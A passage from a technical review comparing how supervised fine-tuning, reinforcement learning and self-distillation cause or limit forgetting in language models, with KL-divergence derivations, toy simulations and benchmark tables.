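to a wording that the teacher uses with frequency ρ, leaving aside the part that lies along the true rule. With four wordings and a teacher who always uses the same one, the favourite gains 0.375ημ and each of the others loses 0.125ημ. On an old prompt that happens to resemble μ, the favourite's score rises for no good reason, and it can overtake every wording of the correct meaning. Liang and colleagues prove that if the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other, SFT produces errors on the old task from the start of training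 and for some time afterwards. RL rewards all wordings alike, never develops a preference between them, and keeps its error at zero.

This gives a concrete reason why needless drift does harm. Copying the teacher's choice of wording moves the model further than the closest correct policy would, and the model can store that choice only in weights that other prompts also use. RL's perfect score is an idealisation, however, because it requires wordings that start exactly equal and a gradient averaged over every possible answer. Lochab and colleagues found that random sampling is enough to break such ties.

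Evidence from an actual language model is less clear. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) identified 297 attention heads that Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct relied on to answer chemistry questions. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. After training on science questions, the SFT model still used 52% of these heads and the RL model 68%. The RL model also forgot less, yet its outputs had moved further from the base model's than the SFT model's had. This seems to contradict the drift account, but it does not test the relation that Shenfeld and colleagues reported, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old benchmarks instead of the new task and started RL from the SFT model instead of the base model. The result does suggest that the size of the change in a model's outputs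 does not always show how many of the original heads it still uses.

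## The view that reverse KL leaves old behaviour in place

RL forgets less than SFT, although the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL suggests it should be more likely to drop old behaviour. Chen and colleagues found this at about the same time as Shenfeld and colleagues, but explained it differently. They argue that RL would forget more if the model's distribution had a single peak, but that with several peaks, reverse KL can move one onto the new task and leave the rest alone. Forward KL instead takes probability from the old peaks to cover the new data.

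Lambert's textbook adopts this explanation, describing mode-seeking as "a structural property of reverse KL" that preserves what the model knew. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves a version of the explanation for a simple model. However, its theorems compare reverse KL on a target that includes the old behaviour with forward KL on a target that omits it. When both have the same target, they preserve largely the same behaviour.

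### SFT, Self-SFT and RL on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models (Llama with one and eight billion parameters, and Qwen with 1.5 and seven billion) separately on each of three tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on competition mathematics, and on two sets of safety prompts.

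They compared three methods. SFT used correct answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. Self-SFT used correct answers from the base model itself, which made five attempts at each prompt before training. RL used GRPO with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05. The table gives SFT and GRPO results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative drop means the other tasks improved.

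| Base model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Training the Llama model on MMLU with SFT lowered its score on other tasks by 38.5 points, while GRPO caused no drop and improved MMLU more. The IFEval results are harder to interpret because SFT gained more than GRPO there, so some of its larger drop on other tasks may come from learning more. The main comparison also uses one learning rate per model, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best of many runs. Better tuning might narrow these gaps, but they are large on Countdown, where SFT learned less than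 GRPO and forgot far more.

SFT harmed open-ended conversation even more. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's reply to one from GPT-4. The Llama 8B model won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. For Qwen 7B the figures were 36.5%, 34.6% and 0.4%.

Self-SFT did not reliably reduce forgetting. It helped the one-billion-parameter Llama model on IFEval, where the drop was 6.9 points against 26.2 for ordinary SFT. But after training on MMLU, the same model lost 34.6 points under Self-SFT, 28.9 under SFT and 0.3 under GRPO. The MMLU result fits the drift account poorly, because SFT on oracle labels forgot less than RL in ParityMNIST, and correct answers sampled from the base model are the closest equivalent to those labels for a language model.

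The small number of samples may be part of the reason. Five attempts at a prompt give at most five fixed answers, which represent the whole distribution poorly, and the models trained on them twice. Forward KL covers all the peaks of its target, but a few isolated answers have very few peaks. *TMS* (2026) makes a related point about SFT with one reference answer per prompt.

### Learners with one peak and with two

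To explain their results, Chen and colleagues replaced the language model with Gaussian curves on a line. The ideal outcome was a mixture of two Gaussians, with 75% of the probability in an old peak at −3 and 25% in a narrower new peak at 3.5. For forward KL, they drew training points from the new peak, as SFT does when its dataset covers only the new task. For reverse KL, they drew points from the learner's own curve. They measured forgetting as the drop in how much of the old peak's area the learner's curve covered, and stopped training once its coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9.

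The first learner was a single Gaussian that started at −3.2, very near the old peak. By the time it had learned the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. A single Gaussian cannot fit both peaks well, so the learner forgot most of what it had covered under both methods. It forgot slightly less under forward KL because that method stretched the curve across the gap and left more of it over the old peak. This matches the usual account of mode-covering, though the difference of 0.06 is small.

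The second learner had two Gaussians, with 75% of its probability at −3.5 and 25% at 0.5. This time forward KL did worse than reverse KL. At a learning rate of 0.15, forward KL stretched the second curve towards the new data and then took probability from the first, losing 0.12 of the old peak. At 0.01, the learner forgot less but failed to learn the new peak. Reverse KL, also at 0.01, moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first largely unchanged.

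In the second simulation, the learner starts with an extra peak partway to the new task's peak. Chen and colleagues think this is closer to a language model, which can already do many things. That is plausible for a task like MMLU, but less so for a task unlike anything the model has done before. When they placed the extra peak four, five or six units from the new task's peak instead of three, the learner began to forget under reverse KL too.

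The paper's main text presents both objectives as fitted to the new peak, but its appendix gives the full mixture as the target of the reverse-KL runs. If the target was the mixture, the reverse-KL runs used information about the old peak that the forward-KL runs lacked, since those were trained only on points from the new peak. If the target was the new peak alone, the old peak is absent at the reverse-KL minimum and can only have survived because training stopped before reaching that minimum. Either way, the simulation does not show that the direction of the divergence protects old behaviour by itself.

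### Two kinds of forgetting in a mixture

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan took over the two-peak picture and made it precise. Let O be the distribution of old behaviour and N the distribution of new behaviour. The ideal outcome is a mixture with a share t of old behaviour:

p(y) = t·O(y) + (1 − t)·N(y).

The learner is a mixture too, with its own versions O′ and N′ of the two components and a share m of old behaviour:

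π(y) = m·O′(y) + (1 − m)·N′(y).

Training can change m and both components. The learner can represent the ideal outcome exactly, so any forgetting must come from the objective, not from a lack of capacity.

In this model, forgetting takes two forms. Mass forgetting means the best value of m is zero, so the learner stops producing old behaviour even though it still has the right component for it. Old-component drift means m stays above zero but O′ moves away from O. For example, if the old behaviour is refusing harmful requests with a polite explanation, a learner that never refuses any more shows mass forgetting, while one that refuses as often as before but gives garbled explanations shows old-component drift. Old-component drift is a different quantity from the output drift that Shenfeld and colleagues measured.

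The mathematics is simplest if no output can come from both components. The KL divergence then splits into a part for the shares and a part for each component:

KL(p ‖ π) = t log(t/m) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − m)) + t KL(O ‖ O′) + (1 − t) KL(N ‖ N′),

KL(π ‖ p) = m log(m/t) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − t)) + m KL(O′ ‖ O) + (1 − m) KL(N′ ‖ N).

If O′ already equals O, its term in either formula is at its minimum of zero, so neither direction of KL changes it. Training can then improve N′ without changing O′, as long as the two have separate parameters.

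### Why SFT on new data removes the old share

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan model SFT as forward KL towards N alone, because the dataset contains only new behaviour. With no overlap, the loss becomes

KL(N ‖ π) = −log(1 − m) + KL(N ‖ N′).

The first term rises with m. It is 1.39 nats for a learner that gives 75% of its probability to old behaviour, 0.29 for one that gives 25%, and zero for one that gives none. The quality of the old component does not affect the loss, because the training data contain no examples of old behaviour.

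The result also holds when the components overlap. Suppose the learner already has both components exactly right and adjusts only m. Write X(y) = O(y)/N(y), which is large for outputs typical of old behaviour. The learner's distribution is then N(y)·(1 − m + m·X(y)), and the loss is

KL(N ‖ π) = −E[log(1 − m + m·X(y))], with y from N.

The average of X over N is 1, because the probabilities in O add up to one. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log X cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, which is log 1 = 0. The loss is therefore never negative, and it equals zero only when m = 0. Since it is convex and has zero slope at m = 0, it keeps rising as m moves away from 0. The argument holds for any two different distributions, not only Gaussians.

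The learner also moves steadily towards that minimum. Let m be the logistic function of an adjustable score, the usual way of keeping a probability between 0 and 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is

m − E[probability that y came from the old component], with y from N.

The second quantity is the probability, under the model, that a new example came from the old distribution. If the old and new distributions don't overlap, this probability is zero and every step lowers m. If they do overlap, it is above zero for some new examples, which slows the decline in m but never stops it.

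How far the old share, m, falls depends on how long training lasts. Without overlap, m changes at a rate of −m²(1 − m) when training follows the gradient continuously, so the decline slows sharply as m approaches zero. Starting from 0.75, m takes about 3 units of training time to halve, 12 to fall to 0.1 and 104 to fall to 0.01. The theorem implies that SFT on new data will keep pushing m toward zero, but not that two passes through a dataset are enough to get it there.

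### Why reverse KL towards the mixture keeps it

For reverse KL, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan take the whole mixture p as the target. They first prove that the best learner has m = t and the correct new component. This follows almost directly, because the learner can equal p and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal.

Their more informative result concerns old-component drift when the peaks overlap. Take two Gaussians of equal width and measure positions in standard deviations from the old peak. The true new peak lies at δ and the learner's new component is currently at d. If the learner's old component is exactly right, the gradient of reverse KL with respect to its position is

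m · (e₁·d − e₂·δ).

Here e₁ and e₂ are misassignment probabilities. Each is the probability that an output came from the new component, averaged over outputs drawn from the old peak, with e₁ calculated from the learner's mixture and e₂ from the target's. Gradient descent pulls the old component towards the true new peak in proportion to e₂ and pushes it away from the learner's own new component in proportion to e₁. The pull and push cancel once the learner matches the target.

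Misassignment becomes rare as the peaks move apart. For the target,

e₂ = E[(1 − t)N(y) / (t·O(y) + (1 − t)N(y))], with y from O.

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Applying this to the denominator gives

e₂ ≤ ½ √((1 − t)/t) · ∫ √(O(y)N(y)) dy.

The integral is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a standard measure of overlap, which equals exp(−δ²/8) for Gaussians of equal width. When the shares are equal, the square root is 1 and the bound is ½ exp(−δ²/8).

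| Separation δ | Upper bound on misassignment | Bound multiplied by δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.03 |

The last column matters because the gradient multiplies the probability by the distance. The bound allows a substantial pull on the old component at two standard deviations but almost none at six.

The bound for e₁ has the same form, with d in place of δ and m in place of t, so it depends on where the learner's new component currently is. If the true new peak is six standard deviations away but the learner's component has only reached two, the bound on e₁ at equal shares is still 0.30. The bound therefore gives little protection early in training when a new skill begins as a variation on an old one, however distinct the two eventually become. This fits the simulations in which the learner forgot under reverse KL when the new peak was far from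 anything it already had.

Another theorem shows that training converges exponentially fast once the learner is close enough to the target, in a region where the loss curves upwards in every direction. It does not guarantee that a learner starting elsewhere will reach that region. All of these results describe exact averages. In practice, if the learner's share of old behaviour has become very low, a small batch of its samples may contain none. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan address this by adding old samples.

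Reverse KL and SFT both limit how far the old component drifts. In the case without overlap, neither moves an old component that is already correct. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge that SFT controls this drift too, but consider it unimportant under SFT because the old component's share vanishes anyway. In their model, SFT and RL therefore differ only in their effect on the share m.

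### Giving both directions the same target

The share of old behaviour falls to zero under SFT but not under reverse KL because only the reverse-KL target was defined to contain any. Isolating the effect of the KL direction requires changing it separately from the target. The next table does this, giving the loss in nats for components that don't overlap and are already correct, with a target mixture that is 75% old behaviour.

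| Learner's old share m | Forward KL, new only | Reverse KL, new only | Forward KL, mixture | Reverse KL, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.39 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | infinite | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | infinite | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | infinite | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 1.39 |

Forward and reverse KL are both lowest when the learner puts 0.75 of its probability on the old behaviour if the target is the mixture, and none if the target is the new behaviour alone. So the target determines how much of the old behaviour the learner keeps, and the direction of the KL affects only how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum.

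Judged by how steeply the loss rises, forward KL protects old behaviour better than reverse KL. Forward KL grows without limit as the learner abandons old behaviour that the target contains, whereas reverse KL reaches at most 1.39 nats. Reverse KL also penalises old behaviour more heavily when the target is N, which contains only new behaviour. The infinite entries come from assuming that old outputs are impossible under N, but reverse KL is still larger when the peaks overlap. With Gaussians six standard deviations apart and a learner that is 75% old, reverse KL towards N is about 12.9 nats and forward KL about 1.4. This fits the usual labels but leaves Chen and colleagues' language-model results unexplained.

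Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove part of this themselves, in a lemma about replay: forward KL on data with a fraction of old examples keeps exactly that fraction. *PG-SFT* (2026) describes another way to put old behaviour into the target of forward KL. It adds a penalty λ KL(π₀ ‖ π) to the SFT loss at each token, where π₀ is the base model. The combined loss has the same minimum as SFT towards a blended target, in which token v has probability

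λ/(1 + λ) · π₀(v) + 1/(1 + λ) if v is the example's token, and λ/(1 + λ) · π₀(v) otherwise.

Suppose the base model gives the example's token a probability of 0.1 and another token 0.6. Ordinary SFT has targets of 1 and 0 for these tokens. With λ = 1, the targets become 0.55 and 0.30, so the model is trained to keep half of the probability it gave the other token. Both objectives use forward KL.

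### What the target of RL contains

The theorems could still explain the experiments if the target of RL, as practised, included the old behaviour. With a KL penalty of strength β, that target is the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). If the base model gives 75% of its probability to old behaviour and 25% to new, and the reward is 1 for new behaviour and 0 for old, the old share of the target is 52% at β = 1. At β = 0.05, the strength that Chen and colleagues used, the probability of new behaviour is multiplied by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the old share falls to six parts in a billion.

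To make the target equal the mixture p, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use the reward

r(y) = β log(p(y)/π₀(y)).

This reward is high for outputs that the base model produces too rarely and low for those it produces too often. If old behaviour makes up 95% of the base model's outputs and 75% of the mixture's, each new output receives a reward of 1.61β and each old one −0.24β. Computing the reward requires knowing in advance how much old behaviour to keep, which can't be determined by checking whether the final answer is right.

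Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also analyse a reward objective that can lose the old share. TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem, maximises log E[exp(ηr)] minus a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, where r is the reward and a larger η gives high rewards more weight. If new behaviour earns more and there is no penalty, the objective is highest when the old share is zero. With overlapping Gaussians, the old share also falls to zero if the penalty is too weak. For peaks four standard deviations apart, a reference that is 75% old, η = 1, and rewards of 1 for new behaviour and 0 for old, the penalty's coefficient has to exceed about 0.07 to prevent this.

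Many current training recipes have no KL penalty, and without it the formal link between RL and reverse KL doesn't hold. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that the developers of GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models left it out. In most of Chen and colleagues' runs, GRPO caused about as little forgetting without the penalty as with it.

Within the new task, mode-seeking does reduce the variety of solutions, as expected. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse KL causes RL to collapse onto single solutions to reasoning problems, and proposes an approximation to forward KL over groups of sampled answers. Researchers therefore use mode-seeking to explain both the loss of alternative solutions to one problem and the preservation of abilities on other problems. Both can happen in the same training run because a second way to solve an equation and the ability to write code are different kinds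 of thing, although the mixture model represents each as a peak.

### Separate prompts, shared weights and overlapping tasks

A language model has a separate output distribution for every prompt, and users choose the prompts. Suppose a model is trained to give new answers to chemistry questions and forgets nothing else. Its share of old behaviour is then zero on chemistry questions and one on requests for code. The overall share depends on how often users ask for code, which training can't change. The loss for SFT on chemistry answers includes no code prompts, so the proof that m falls to zero doesn't apply directly to this training.

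The mixture model fits better if the mixture describes the language model's inference about what a prompt calls for. Chen and colleagues drew on this idea, which comes from Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's work on task inference. On this reading, m is the probability that the language model treats a prompt as calling for its old behaviour, and SFT lowers m on new prompts and, through the shared weights, on others too. The AlpacaEval results fit this reading. A language model whose win rate falls from 41.6% to zero after learning an arithmetic puzzle may well be responding to ordinary conversation as if it were more of the puzzle. Forgetting of this kind would suppress the old component without removing it, so it could still be recovered.

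An experiment by Chu and colleagues, which Lambert describes, comes closer to making old and new behaviour compete on similar prompts. They trained a model to navigate using compass directions and then tested it with "left" and "right". RL raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, and SFT reduced it to 1.3%. The result fits new behaviour displacing old behaviour, but we can't tell from it whether the direction of KL or the source of the training text was responsible.

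Shared weights are a more serious omission, because the proofs rely on the old and new components having separate parameters. Suppose instead that one number shifts both peaks at once, that the new peak needs to move three standard deviations, and that the old one is already in the right place. With well-separated peaks and shares fixed at 75% and 25%, the KL divergence to the mixture after a shift of s is

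0.75 · s²/2 + 0.25 · (3 − s)²/2,

in either direction. Its minimum is at s = 0.75. The old peak has moved three quarters of a standard deviation from where it should be, and the new one is still 2.25 short. If the loss covers only the new peak, s goes to 3 and the old peak moves the whole way with it. No amount of separation between the peaks helps, since the influence now passes through the parameter and not through overlapping outputs.

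Liang, Balasubramanian and colleagues object that the mixture account leaves the mechanism of forgetting unexplained. In their own model, which distinguishes the choice of meaning from the choice of wording, separate prompts share weights, and no old behaviour has to give way to a new one. They prove that, for the same model and prompt, SFT and RL push the choice of meaning in the same direction, and that the RL step is the SFT step multiplied by the probability the model already gives to the correct meaning. Apart from this scaling, the methods differ only in how they change the choice of wording, which is where SFT's errors come from. If the model starts with no preference between wordings, the average SFT step does not cause these errors when the teacher uses all wordings equally often or when the new prompts average to zero. Their explanation does not involve the old share of a mixture.

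It is also unclear how far apart real tasks are. Reverse KL protects the old behaviour almost completely at δ = 6 but only weakly at δ = 2, and δ is measured in standard deviations, which have no obvious meaning for a distribution over texts. Writing code and refusing dangerous requests may seem far apart, but a request for help with computer security can call for either. Where an old and a new behaviour are easily confused, the bound allows a considerable pull on the old one. Safety training has many such cases, since harmless and harmful requests often differ by only a few words. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan extend their results to more than two peaks and to a wider family of smooth single-peaked distributions, but leave models with richer kinds of behaviour to future work.

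## The view that a model can teach itself without forgetting

In the mixture theorems, the model keeps its old behaviour because the training target includes it. An ordinary set of example answers doesn't include that behaviour, but a copy of the model does, so several groups have turned to self-distillation. They hope that a copy with a worked answer in its prompt can use the new material but otherwise writes as the base model would, so that a student can learn to match it while staying close to the base model. The student would then drift as little as it does under RL, even on tasks for which nobody can write a reward function.

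### Why a model's own words should disturb it less

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the training text comes from a source that gives token v a probability of q(v) at some position, where the model gives it π(v). With step size η, SFT pushes the logit of v, on average, by

η · (q(v) − π(v)).

If the model already gave a token in the example a probability of 0.95, the push on it is 0.05η. At a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99η, about twenty times as large. Text from another author contains many low-probability tokens, and many of them reflect only that author's phrasing.

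By the same formula, a model learns nothing on average from its own unaltered samples, because q equals π and the updates cancel. The teacher has to differ from the student, either because a filter removes wrong answers or because the teacher's prompt contains extra information. Ideally the two differ only where the new task requires it.

How much a student model forgets seems to depend on how closely it matches the model that wrote its training answers. Cheng and colleagues ran SFT on answers written by Qwen3-32B and found that Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base. They attribute this to the closer match between the two Qwen models. However, the two students also differ in other ways, such as Gemma's earlier instruction tuning.

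### Rewriting the answers before training

The simplest way to use this idea is to change the dataset without changing the training method. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed the base model each question with its reference answer and asked it to write its own response, using the reference as a guide. For mathematics, they kept the original answer if the new version reached a different final answer. They then ran ordinary SFT on the resulting dataset. They named this Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, or SDFT, but that name now usually refers to a different method from 2026, so "the 2024 rewriting method" is clearer.

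Most of their experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat and LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The next table gives the results, in percentages, of training on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The adversarial suffixes are strings meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, and the last row shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model.

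| Measure | Before training | SFT on original answers | SFT on rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic accuracy | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 99.8 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Safe replies with adversarial suffixes | 88.9 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| Preferred in conversation | 66.0 | 23.4 | 66.7 |

Rewriting completely preserved the model's conversational ability but recovered less than a third of the lost safety. It did better on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, where 72.7% of replies under adversarial suffixes were safe with rewriting and 26.5% without it. It did little for a model trained on code, whose accuracy at calling software tools fell from 19.6% to 8.0% with rewriting and to 3.6% with ordinary SFT.

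Yang and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten answers in the dataset. As that share rose, the trained model's replies to harmful requests stayed closer to the base model's, its weights changed less, and its scores on other tasks improved. This fits the drift account, and here the model drifted on prompts unrelated to the new task.

### How much of the damage comes from improbable tokens

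Rewriting changes the content of an answer as well as its probability. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log probability per token, so a perplexity of 5 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the human solutions to a set of Python exercises had an average perplexity of 4.83, compared with 1.69 for the model's rewritten versions and 1.16 for correct solutions it had written unaided.

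Training on the human solutions lowered the model's scores on other tasks by an average of 34.7% of their original value. Training on the rewritten solutions lowered them by 5.3%, and training on the model's own solutions raised them by 3.1%. Wu and colleagues then trained on the human solutions again, but left out of the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5, which means a probability below 0.4. This excluded between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens and prevented nearly all the forgetting, with scores on other tasks falling by only 0.2%.

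A control experiment on Gemma 2 2B complicates this apparently strong evidence that improbable tokens cause forgetting. Training on all the tokens caused 38.2% forgetting. Leaving out the least probable quarter eliminated it, but leaving out a random quarter also reduced it, to 8.6%, and leaving out the *most* probable quarter reduced it to 7.9%. In that last run the model still trained on every improbable token, yet forgetting fell by about four fifths. The learning rate also had a large effect. When Wu and colleagues lowered it for the Llama model from 2×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, training on the unmasked human solutions caused 1.6% forgetting instead of 34.7%, and the model got slightly better at Python instead of slightly worse. Improbable tokens probably do harm, but much of the headline gap comes from poorly chosen settings in the baseline.

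Masking also can't teach a model a fact that is new to it, because such a fact consists largely of improbable tokens, which the loss skips. The rewriting method keeps those tokens but fixes the text before training starts. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT also fixed its text beforehand, and it didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

### Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) keep the teacher that sees a worked answer but have the student write the training text. Shenfeld was also first author on *RL's Razor*. With the new method, SDFT, the researchers try to get the benefits described in that paper by using demonstrations instead of a reward.

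The prompt for the student, π, contains only the question, x. The prompt for the teacher, q, contains x, then the demonstration, c, introduced as an example of a response, and then the instruction "Now answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process".

1. The student writes one answer y to x.
2. The teacher reads that answer, with c in its prompt, and gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. It writes nothing itself.
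3. The training program compares the two sets of probabilities at each position and changes the student's weights to bring them closer.
4. The teacher's weights φ move a little towards the student's weights θ, by the rule φ ← αθ + (1 − α)φ.

With hₜ for the part of the answer before position t, the loss is

L = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | x, hₜ) ‖ q(· | x, c, hₜ) ) ], with y from π.

By the chain rule for probabilities, this sum equals the reverse KL between student and teacher over whole answers. The gradient that Shenfeld and colleagues use is

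E[ Σₜ Σᵥ π(v | x, hₜ) · log( π(v | x, hₜ) / q(v | x, c, hₜ) ) · ∇log π(v | x, hₜ) ],

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that at some position the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The log ratios are 1.10, −0.85 and 0, with an average of 0.40 under the student. A step of size η then moves the three logits by −0.42η, +0.38η and +0.04η. Where the two agree on every token, the logits get no push at all.

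This gradient leaves out how a token chosen early in an answer changes the gap between student and teacher later on. An estimator that included this effect brought no measurable gain, and neither did sampling several answers per prompt. Although the derivation uses reverse KL, forward KL at the same positions worked best in practice.

Step 4 makes the teacher an EMA teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues tried values of α between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.01, the teacher takes about 69 steps to absorb half of a change in the student. They chose this slow average because training became unstable when the teacher had the student's current weights.

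### Reading the loss as a reward

SDFT can also be derived as a form of RL. Suppose the KL penalty keeps each new policy close to the current one, πₖ, instead of the base model. As before, rearranging the formula for the best policy, π*, gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β [log π*(y | x) − log πₖ(y | x)] + constant.

Normally one knows the reward and looks for the policy. Shenfeld and colleagues go the other way, which makes this a kind of inverse RL, the recovery of a reward from expert behaviour. They assume that the model with the demonstration in its prompt approximates π*. Dropping β and the constant, the reward becomes

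r(x, y, c) = log π(y | x, c) − log πₖ(y | x).

If the student gives an answer a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.40, the reward is log 8, or 2.08. If the student gives it 0.20 and the teacher 0.02, the reward is −2.30. Maximising this reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the teacher. The reward is also a sum of log ratios, one per token, so it shows which parts of an answer the teacher would have written differently. But the SDFT reward does not measure whether the answer is right. If the teacher misreads the demonstration, its mistakes get a positive reward.

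The derivation therefore depends on the teacher, which has to succeed at the task and stay as close to the current model as a successful policy can. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions on ToolAlpaca, where a model reads a description of some software tools and must produce the right call. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the items by itself and 100% with the demonstration in its prompt. That score is weak evidence on its own, because a model that can see the answer should get it right. The stronger evidence is that the researchers read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them, not just a copied tool call.

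For the second condition, they measured KL divergence from the base model, with the base model as the second argument. The teacher was 0.68 nats away, and a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations was 1.26 nats away. The teacher is closer, but this doesn't show that it is the closest successful policy. By the rejection-sampling formula, a model that is always right must be at least −log 0.42, or 0.87 nats, from one that is right 42% of the time. Since 0.68 is below that minimum, the figures are probably averages per token rather than totals for whole answers, and so can't be compared with the minimum.

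### New skills, new facts and a reasoning model

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool calls and medical questions. They compared SDFT with SFT and with two remedies for forgetting, re-invocation and DFT. Re-invocation follows SFT with on-policy distillation from the base model on general prompts. DFT reweights the SFT loss so that the fixed dataset behaves more like on-policy text. In the table, "new" is accuracy on the task being trained, and "old" is the average over six general benchmarks.

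| Method | Chemistry, new | Chemistry, old | Tools, new | Tools, old | Medicine, new | Medicine, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| SFT, then re-invocation | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

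SDFT learned the most and forgot the least on all three tasks, so its low forgetting can't come from learning less. But averaging hides some losses. After chemistry training, its score for following checkable instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, while its score for writing code rose by three points. SFT scored only 35.3 on the same instructions.

Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on the three tasks in sequence. With SDFT, the model kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas with SFT each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

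The test of learning new facts used Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which the base model knew nothing about. SFT on questions and answers about the articles gave 80% accuracy when every detail had to be right, and SDFT gave 89%. A model that could consult the correct article scored 91%. The gap between SDFT and SFT was wider on questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, where SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%. The teacher needed both the article and a worked answer to produce these SDFT results. With only the article in the teacher's prompt, the student's accuracy fell from 89% to 75%.

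Results with Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, show why the source of the training text can matter so much. The medical dataset contains answers but no reasoning. After SFT, the model's average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. In SDFT, the teacher was given equally brief demonstrations but still reasoned in its usual way. The student's responses averaged 4,180 tokens, and its accuracy rose to 43.7%.

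To test whether the good teacher was enough by itself, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on fixed answers that the teacher had written, once with SFT and once by matching the teacher's probabilities. Both did better than SFT on the original demonstrations and worse than SDFT. This comparison measured accuracy on tool use, not how much each student forgot.

### Where SDFT falls short

SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, and small models do this poorly. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. It also needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time, because the student must generate an answer at every step.

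Students sometimes pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher. A teacher with an article in its prompt may begin "Based on the text", and the student learns to begin that way even without the article. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppresses this, though Shenfeld and colleagues describe the fix as a heuristic. They also had difficulty turning a model that doesn't reason into one that does, because a teacher that stays close to the base model can't demonstrate a very different way of writing.

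Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)* reports more mixed results from an independent implementation with a frozen teacher, tested on the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The company first trained the model on tool calls. At a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁴, SFT lowered the model's score on science questions by 17.2 points from 46.4%, while SDFT left it unchanged. The company then trained the same models on science. The SFT model's tool-call score stayed at 68.0%, while the SDFT model's fell from 66.0% to 61.9%. Thinking Machines count this as 94% retention, but the base model also scored 61.9% before any training, so the SDFT model had lost its whole gain.

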